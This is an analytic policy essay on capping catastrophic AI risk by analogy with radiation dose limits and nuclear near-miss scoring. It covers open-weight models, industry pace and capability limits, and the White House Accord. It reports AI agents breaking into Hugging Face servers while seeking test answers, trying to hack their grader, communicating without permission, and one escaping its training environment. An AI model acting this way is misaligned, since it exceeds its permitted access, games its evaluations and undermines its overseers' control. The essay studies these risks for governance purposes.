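Radiation regulators have left room for newcomers in advance. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body whose recommendations underlie most national rules, recommended in 2007 that each member of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year. The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that reflects harm to the body. The limit covers the total dose from all regulated sources, but not medical treatment or natural background radiation. Each source also has a lower limit, called a dose constraint.

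Britain uses the same system with some additional figures, which appear in the Environment Agency's *Principles for the Assessment of Prospective Public Doses arising from Authorised Discharges* (2012).

| Yearly dose to a member of the public | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| 1 mSv | all regulated sources together (ICRP and Britain) |
| 0.5 mSv | discharges from one site, whoever owns its parts (Britain) |
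| 0.3 mSv | one new source (Britain), or waste disposal (ICRP) |
| 0.15 mSv | a new nuclear power station or waste facility, at the design stage (advice to the British government) |
| about 0.1 mSv | long-lived substances whose build-up nobody can reliably predict (ICRP) |

By the British regulators' conversion, 1 mSv a year corresponds to a yearly risk of death between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000.

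ICRP justifies dose constraints on grounds of fairness. An operator that weighs costs and benefits for society as a whole may choose a plan that exposes a few people to far more radiation than everyone else, and a constraint rules out such plans. The constraint also allows for exposure from other sources, since someone who receives 0.3 mSv from each of three sources is still below 1 mSv. ICRP doesn't regard the constraint as a target and expects operators to reduce doses further where they reasonably can, much as under ALARP.

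The British rule for whole sites prevents companies from gaining an allowance by splitting up. When a restructuring divided the ownership of four nuclear power station sites, the government set a single constraint of 0.5 mSv for each site, to reassure people that standards weren't falling. When regulators compare a total with the 1 mSv limit, they include the effects of past discharges and may add doses from nearby sites.

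An AI regulator could copy this structure but not the fractions. Four radiation sources at 0.3 mSv each would exceed the 1 mSv limit, but few people live near four of them. Every AI developer, however, can put everyone at risk, so if each of the eight could use 30% of the ceiling, the total could reach 240 in a million. The regulator therefore has to base the shares on the number of developers it expects. If it planned for 20, it could set each share at 4 in a million from the start and avoid cutting shares later.

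Britain also lets some older facilities exceed the 0.3 mSv it allows new ones, as long as regulators review them regularly, presumably because rebuilding a plant is harder than designing a clean one. Established AI developers have a weaker claim to such leniency because they replace their models often.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

A share of the risk total works only if the developer holding it can reduce its risk when the regulator asks. The developer of a hosted model can improve its filters, ban users or switch the model off. A developer loses these options on the day it releases an open-weight model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that people can remove the model's safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. For highly capable models, AISI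 calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Suppose a developer releases three models a year, and each adds 1 in a million to the yearly risk. If it hosts them and retires each after two years, its risk levels off at 6 in a million. If it publishes the weights, the old models stay in circulation. Their risk may fall over time as defences improve and people lose interest. If a is the risk from each year's new models and d is the fraction by which the old risk falls each year, the risk in year t is

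Rₜ = a + (1 − d)Rₜ₋₁,

which eventually levels off at a ÷ d.

| Illustrative yearly risk, in a million | Hosted, retired after two years | Open weights, risk falls 20% a year | Open weights, risk never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Year 2 | 6 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Year 3 | 6 | 7.3 | 9 |
| Year 5 | 6 | 10.1 | 15 |
| Year 10 | 6 | 13.4 | 30 |
| Long run | 6 | 15 | keeps rising |

The hosting developer always stays within its share of 7.5. The open-weight developer exceeds its share in the third or fourth year, although it releases the same number of equally risky models. If it closed down after year 10, the risk from its old models would exceed its share for two more years, even while falling by 20% a year.

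The ICRP has a method for substances that build up in this way. Regulators can calculate the "dose commitment", the total dose that one year's discharges will cause over time. If the operator discharges the same amount every year, the yearly dose eventually rises to that total. The earlier rule for open-weight models works the same way, because it records all of a model's future risk in the year of release. If a model's yearly risk falls by 20% each year, its total risk is 5 in a million. Three models would use up 15 in a million, so the developer could see in the first year that its share covers only one model.

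Nobody knows how quickly the risk from an open-weight model declines, and it could rise at first if people find better ways to use the model. ICRP handles such uncertainty with a tighter constraint, about a third of the usual one. The equivalent constraint here would be 2.5 in a million for a developer's open-weight models.

Even a full share would rule out open-weight models that help attackers more than slightly. In the biological example, an open-weight model that makes success six times as likely, with no working safeguards, would add 5,000 in a million a year, or 50 times the ceiling. To stay within 7.5 in a million, the model could not raise an attacker's chance of success by even 1%. An open-weight developer therefore has to control its risk mainly through what it trains the model to do.

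### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The gap between open and closed models determines how long society has to prepare before a new ability becomes available without safeguards. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well in cyberattack tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, collects similar comparisons. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures.

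| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | overall capability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | overall capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | benchmark scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the tests used. An undated LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025, but it cautions that its newer figure doesn't show whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed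 models made in April 2026. According to Aspen Digital, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, released in the summer, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the newest closed models.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, one could reach the same level of capability by about April 2027. Whatever developers of hosted models do to keep that capability from attackers would then protect the public for only about half a year, unless defenders used the time well.

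There is also some evidence about the danger of current open models:

- GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and hazardous biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark.
- The newer GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, as Epoch AI reported in October.
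- One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with an older Claude model. It estimates the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model was also less capable.

Low prices let attackers afford more attempts. But none of these results gives a yearly probability of catastrophe, and AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. Closed models have weaknesses too. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that got past the safeguards of models from xAI and Google, but those companies can fix the problem for every user at once.

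### The benefits of openness and the dispute over added risk

Organisations can adapt an open-weight model to their work and run it on their own computers, so their data never reaches the developer. The developer also can't change or withdraw a model that an organisation depends on. AISI lists these advantages and adds that some safety research, including its own, requires access to the weights.

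Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly. Both may be right about different defenders, since a technology company with good engineers can put a new model to use within hours, while most hospitals have to wait for someone to sell them a product.

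Companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other companies host the model. This benefits Moonshot and its users, but the risk of misuse extends to people who never use the model.

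The harder dispute is whether another open model adds much risk when attackers can already download an equally good one. Williams and colleagues note a parallel with research on dangerous viruses, where people sometimes argue that one more laboratory adds relatively little risk if several already study the same virus, but that work on a new pathogen is harder to justify. They add that these laboratories, unlike AI companies, are under strict regulatory oversight.

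The argument is sound for a true duplicate, but someone has to keep a running total. In the biological example, suppose developers successively publish models that make an attack two, three and six times as likely to succeed, and that the same 20 groups always use the best one. The added yearly risk rises to 0.1%, then 0.2%, then 0.5%. If the regulator assigns each developer only the increase it causes, the shares are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points, which add up to the correct total. The developer of a later copy of the third model is assigned no share. Attacks that combine several models would still have to be counted separately.

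### Developers outside the jurisdiction

Hall writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of Chinese open-weight models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. As of August 2026, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly didn't cover open-weight models. Graham Webster of Stanford says China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

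A government that wants to protect its people from the total risk would have to subtract the risk from foreign developers before setting domestic shares. Suppose foreign developers add 30 in a million. After the margin and the reserve, that would leave 30 in a million for the eight domestic developers, and each share would fall from 7.5 to 3.75 in a million.

Precedents differ on whether to subtract uncontrolled sources from the total before dividing it. US river pollution plans set aside part of the total for pollution that permits can't control, and divide the rest. Radiation regulators exclude natural background from the 1 mSv limit. ICRP describes 1 mSv as a marginal increase above background, so subtracting the background from it would leave nothing to allocate.

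The same could happen with AI. One foreign developer running a 0.1% yearly risk would exceed the ceiling tenfold, leaving every domestic developer with a share of zero. But closing all eight domestic developers would reduce the total risk only from 1,060 to 1,000 in a million, and some of their customers would move to the foreign one. If two governments each subtracted the other country's risk from the ceiling, each would also have a reason to let its own companies expand first, since whatever share one country used would be unavailable to the other.

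A government should therefore treat released models and active foreign developers differently. Open-weight models already in circulation, wherever they come from, pose a risk that no later decision can undo, so the government should subtract that risk from the ceiling. It should report the risk from active foreign developers separately and subtract it only while that leaves domestic companies a workable share. Beyond that point, the government has to admit that it can't meet the ceiling alone. It can keep domestic companies to their existing shares and use the published total to argue for an international agreement.

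A government also has some influence over foreign models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A government can't recall a model's weights once they are released, but it may be able to regulate the domestic cloud companies that offer the model as a service.

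Distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers, makes it harder to decide which developer is responsible for a risk. If a foreign company distils a hosted American model and publishes the result, the original developer has contributed to a risk that its safeguards were supposed to prevent. The total should include that risk once. The company that chose to publish the copy should normally be charged for it, but a regulator can't charge a company outside its jurisdiction. Charging the original developer for all of the risk would punish it for being copied, but charging it nothing would give it little reason to look for customers who harvest answers in bulk. A reasonable compromise is to charge it only if it neglected precautions that the regulator required.

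### Cheaper training and more claimants

The number of developers that need a share will probably grow, because reaching a given level of ability takes less and less computation. Epoch AI estimates the computation used to train models and combines benchmark results into a single capability score. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 126. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released in December 2025, scored 146 with about a fifth of the training computation. Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, scored within two points of it, apparently with about a tenth of the computation, though Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. These comparisons may also leave out some of the computation involved if a newer model was trained on an older one's answers.

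The definition of a frontier developer therefore affects the total. If the rules cover only companies near the current frontier, the number of shares may stay fairly stable, but a model that was at the frontier last year is no longer counted, even though it is just as dangerous. A fixed threshold for training compute has a similar gap. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. The rules should instead cover any model above a fixed level of dangerous capability, even if it is far behind the frontier.

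The number of claimants could then become unmanageable. If the number doubled every year from eleven, equal shares would fall from 7.3 to 0.9 in a million within three years. Radiation regulators avoid this problem by exempting very small sources. The International Atomic Energy Agency considers a dose of about 0.01 mSv a year, a hundredth of the public limit, low enough to exempt a practice from control. An AI regulator could likewise exempt developers below a hundredth of its ceiling, or 1 in a million. But 200 exempt developers at that level would together pose twice the permitted risk, so the regulator would need to set a fixed allowance for the whole group and lower the exemption level whenever the group's combined risk exceeded it.

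## Common limits on capability and pace

No test can show directly that a developer's yearly risk is 7.5 in a million. In autumn 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limiting how capable AI models become and how quickly they improve, which are easier to measure. Safety frameworks already tie safeguards to a model's abilities within one company, but these limits would apply to the whole industry.

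### Amodei's plan for slowing down

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents even tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

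Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. Each frontier developer would first give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and by November Amodei reported that evaluators had begun work there and that the White House was establishing a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

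Amodei does not want to halt training, but he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

Whether a slower pace would reduce the total risk depends on how fast safety research moves in the meantime. Suppose improving models would double the eight developers' total of 0.8% every year, while better safeguards would halve it every two years. After four years the total would be 3.2%. If capabilities advanced at half the speed and safety research kept its pace, the total would still be 0.8%. The benefit would be smaller if safety research slowed down too, which is plausible because safety researchers learn from the newest models and use them in their work.

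In late November Amodei followed up with five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

1. Developers must assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test frontier models. The government can block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
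3. Every frontier developer must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. A much more capable model might, for example, have to wait before anyone could use it to improve later models.
5. The law must moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle, like a risk limit per model, does not limit the total risk. The fifth applies to the whole industry, but it limits the rate of progress rather than the risk.

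Anthropic has begun to apply some of these limits to itself. It waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving its successors, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January. If a company trained a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 12%. The two-month postponement is a larger concession, though Anthropic can reverse either decision at any time.

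### OpenAI's movable limits

OpenAI's proposal concerns how capable models may become. In a post on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

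*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules have to be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, hurt it competitively. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

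As a yardstick they suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of a word, or token, across an enormous amount of text. To measure its perplexity, researchers give it text it has never seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each correct token. For N tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N, and perplexity = e^loss.

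A lower loss means better prediction, so a cap on capability would be a minimum loss. OpenAI has measured loss on its own unpublished code since GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. This seemingly small gain accompanied a very large increase in ability, so a regulator would need to measure loss very precisely.

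Perplexity has some advantages over computing power as a basis for limits, because a limit on computation would miss developers' steady gains in efficiency. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one of several measures.

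### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most serious is that loss does not register what happens after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code, and this can make it far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's capability index:

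| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Companies can also shift their measured loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. A cap on pretraining would push them to improve their models through reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. Because each company measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves.

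Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models built on base models with equal perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into other improvements.

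Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies could check the results. Combining measures seems better than using perplexity alone, partly because the ability to evade monitoring is much more directly related to the danger. But the companies would also have to agree on what to do when a model exceeds the limit on one measure and not on the others.

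### What the White House Accord requires

The agreement that companies actually signed in the autumn limits neither capability nor pace. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies with frontier models should have:

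- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four sets a shared level of risk. An auditor could confirm that two companies' controls worked as intended even if one company's models were ten times as dangerous as the other's. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

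The companies' promise to meet regularly to set standards could still help with adding up risk. They could use the meetings to agree on one definition of catastrophe and a common format for estimates. Auditors with access to each company could then check the figures that go into a total.

### Eight developers under one cap

A limit on capability controls what one model can do, and a limit on pace controls how soon models can do it. The total catastrophic risk also depends on how many companies have such models and what those companies do with them.

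Suppose a common cap works perfectly and all eight developers reach it. Each makes three releases a year, with a combined risk of 0.1%. The table shows what happens if the number of developers or releases doubles while every model stays at the cap. The last column shows each developer's equal share if a ceiling held the total at 0.8% instead.

| Illustrative case | Total under the cap | Share for each developer under a ceiling |
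|---|---|---|
| 8 developers, 3 releases each | 0.8% | 0.10% |
| 8 developers, 6 releases each | 1.6% | 0.10% |
| 16 developers, 3 releases each | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| 16 developers, 6 releases each | 3.2% | 0.05% |

The total quadruples even though no company exceeds the cap. A cap could even encourage this increase, because companies that can't offer a more capable model will compete through more products, lower prices and wider use, while weaker companies catch up.

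These totals assume that each release adds a separate risk. If the same 20 groups of attackers tried every developer, as in one version of the biological example, doubling the number of developers would raise the total only from 0.42% to 0.49%. A cap therefore comes closer to limiting misuse by a small, fixed set of attackers than to limiting accidents or loss of control.

The cap also has to be low enough to be safe for open-weight models, whose developers would reach it some months later. Working filters might justify a higher cap for hosted models, but not for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

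| | Ceiling on probability | Cap on capability | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | the estimated chance of catastrophe from all developers | each model's loss or test scores | how fast scores rise, or how long companies wait |
| How to check it | outside experts review the estimates | evaluators repeat the tests | evaluators inspect training records and dates |
| How to game it | optimistic assumptions | models that underperform on tests, or gains the measure misses | splitting one advance into smaller steps, or delaying the tests |
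| Does it bound the total? | yes, if the estimates are right and complete | no | no, though it can slow the increase |

Regulators can check a cap more easily than a ceiling, and a cap limits how much risk each model adds, which a count of companies would miss. Without a cap, if every model made attacks eleven times as likely to succeed instead of six times, the risk from the same eight developers would double. Caps make most sense for loss of control, where probability estimates are too imprecise to support a ceiling. For misuse and accidents, regulators also need a ceiling, or at least limits that tighten as the number of companies and releases grows.

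### Who should set the pace

Some critics object to companies having so much influence over the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that history shows what happens when an industry designs its own regulation. Karpf is particularly worried about embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government makes them, and that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them do will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

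The November principles would partly address this by making evaluators compulsory. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, since one defector could endanger the public. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and that he says complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. The problem of who pays the evaluators remains, but a regulator could reduce it by charging every developer a fee and hiring the evaluators itself.

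The suspicion of self-interest also has some basis. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when they issued their warnings, and ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that they seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks that talk of existential risk distracts from harms such as the military use of AI. Companies also have a commercial stake in which limit is chosen, because a fixed cap lets weaker companies catch up, while a limit on the rate of improvement tends to preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf describes Anthropic as the company that is winning. However, delaying a training run costs money, and a rule that benefits the company proposing it can still reduce risk.

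Others think the proposals are far too weak. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, called for a pause to keep superhuman systems from escaping their makers' control. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate, so getting competitors to copy it would not justify racing them.

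Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In an earlier OpenAI post, *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their own proposal for a worldwide cap on capability faces the same difficulty as a halt, because someone would have to find the developers who exceed the cap.

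Opponents of any limit point to lost benefits and to China. The lost benefits are real, and Amodei, whose father died a few years before a cure for his disease arrived, acknowledges them. Suppose a one-year slowdown postponed treatments that would save a million lives a year and lowered the eventual chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. On expected deaths alone, the slowdown would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe would kill more than 100 million people. The case for slowing down therefore depends mainly on preventing the very largest disasters, or on a bigger reduction in risk.

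Trump has dismissed talk of AI's dangers to humanity as a hoax designed to help China, and the White House adviser David Sacks calls it fearmongering. Amodei proposes combining domestic limits with stricter controls on chips, remote access to data centres, theft of model weights and distillation. Those controls would have to work well to gain the year or two he hopes for. If leading Chinese models are half a year behind and keep their current pace while American developers halve theirs, the Chinese models will catch up in about a year.

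## Checking the total against experience

The last of the six tasks is to check the estimated total against what happens. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale the estimates describe, but a few years without one are consistent with almost any level of risk.

### What a clean record can show

If catastrophes happen at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of getting through T years without one is e^(−λT). Analysts often rule out any rate that would make the observed record less than 5% likely. For a record with no events, that happens when λT exceeds about 3, so the highest rate they can't rule out is

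λ ≈ 3 ÷ T.

After four years without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the total rate is 0.75 a year, or three catastrophes every four years. To support a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year from the record alone, society would need about 30,000 years without one. Counting each developer separately doesn't help. Eight developers provide 32 developer-years in four years, which lowers the limit for each to about 0.09 a year, but the total for all eight is still about 0.75.

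A few years without a catastrophe barely help distinguish a low risk from a much higher one. If the eight developers' total risk is 0.8% a year, the chance of four years without a catastrophe is 97%, and at 8% a year it is still 72%. The early years also involved much weaker models, so they provide little evidence about the risk from current ones.

Analysts can lower the upper limit by adding assumptions. American reactors had run for about 3,840 reactor-years without a large release of radioactivity before people could evacuate. The 3 ÷ T rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the NRC, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) get about 1 in 10,000 from the same record because they also assume beforehand which rates are plausible. They warn that this assumption heavily influences the result.

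### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Nuclear power has had enough accidents to test predicted accident rates. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight commercial reactors that suffered core damage in about 15,247 reactor-years up to 2012, or one in every 1,900 reactor-years. The companies behind three newer designs put the rate between one in 10 million and one in 1.4 million reactor-years. The comparison is partly unfair because the reactors that failed were of other designs. But Raju allowed for exponential improvements in safety and still found the companies' figures virtually impossible to reconcile with the record.

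A more moderate prediction is the average of recent estimates for American plants, about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year according to Siu and colleagues. The table applies each prediction to the years that reactors had run.

| Prediction and record | Accidents expected | Accidents that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of the three companies' figures, worldwide | 0.01 | 8 |
| American average, worldwide | 0.8 | 8 |
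| American average, United States only | 0.2 | 1 |

Counting the three Fukushima reactors as one accident lowers the worldwide total to six, which hardly narrows the gap. The American record is much less conclusive, because there would be about a 17% chance of one accident even if the estimate were right.

Siu and colleagues object that worldwide averages treat all reactors as alike and ignore the improvements that followed each accident. This is a good reason not to judge a particular plant by the averages, but they are still a useful check on estimates of an industry's total risk. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the two should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

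The gap came partly from causes that analysts had left out or treated as independent. The tsunami at Fukushima disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that exactly 12 would fail would be about 1 in 100 billion. According to the US National Academies, risk studies for Japanese plants had covered only events inside the plant. *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) attributes 95% of the risk to external factors.

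A falling number of accidents can be misleading too. Researchers at the University of Sussex and ETH Zurich analysed more than 200 nuclear accidents and found that they had become much rarer, but still estimated that disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima were more likely than not to happen once or twice a century.

### How nuclear regulators use near misses

Regulators can learn more quickly from events that almost became accidents. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. Its main aim was to evaluate the risk from all operating plants together, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

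NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method:

1. Plants report failures and unplanned shutdowns. Reviewers screen out about 85% of the reports.
2. For each remaining event, an analyst takes a computer model of that plant and marks the equipment that failed as failed. Everything else keeps its normal chance of failing.
3. If something had already gone wrong, such as a loss of outside power, the analyst calculates the chance that core damage would have followed. If safety equipment was merely out of order, the score is the extra chance of core damage during that time.
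4. An event that scores at least 1 in a million generally counts as a precursor, and one that scores at least 1 in 1,000 as a significant precursor.

Suppose a plant loses outside power while one of its two backup generators is broken. If the other generator fails 5% of the time, and operators then fail to restore power in time in 10% of those cases, the event scores 0.5%.

| Significant precursor | Chance of core damage |
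|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975: an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled safety systems | 40% |
| Rancho Seco, 1978: faulty instruments delayed the operators' response to a loss of cooling water | 30% |
| Three Mile Island, 1978: relief valves failed to close properly after a shutdown | 0.6% |
| Davis-Besse, 2002: inspectors found a damaged reactor lid and other faults | 0.6% |

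The first two scores add up to 0.7 expected accidents, and the United States had one in the 1970s. But analysts calculated the scores for that decade afterwards and published the first set in 1982. A precursor can also show how an accident might happen. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and in 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where part of the core melted.

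To track the whole industry, analysts add up the year's scores and divide by the number of reactor-years. They count a long-lasting fault in every full year that it existed (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report*, 2019). Faults that dated back to a plant's construction made up about 26% of the summed risk between 1999 and 2018. A few events usually account for most of the risk. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 made up about 65% of it (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, 2025), so simply counting near misses would be a poor measure. For the worst near misses, the regulator has also set an industry-wide goal of no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC, 1999).

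Like ordinary risk estimates, the scores leave out any danger missing from the plant's model. The NRC did not finish adding earthquakes to its models for all plants until December 2017.

### Scoring the Hugging Face incident

The closest AI equivalent to a significant precursor so far is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the models were looking for answers to the tests. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

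OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May one team noticed agents communicating without permission, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the affected system and testing resumed. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. The direct harm was small, and OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

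To score it, an assessor would need to know:

- which harm to score against, such as more than 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- which safeguards failed and which would still have worked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity, but they weren't protecting these tests
- what the models would have done with more access, given that they wanted test answers and not damage
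- how many tests ran under the same conditions, and for how long
- whether other companies have the same weakness. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

Much of this evidence is in internal logs, so outsiders need access to them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did investigate the models' behaviour independently.

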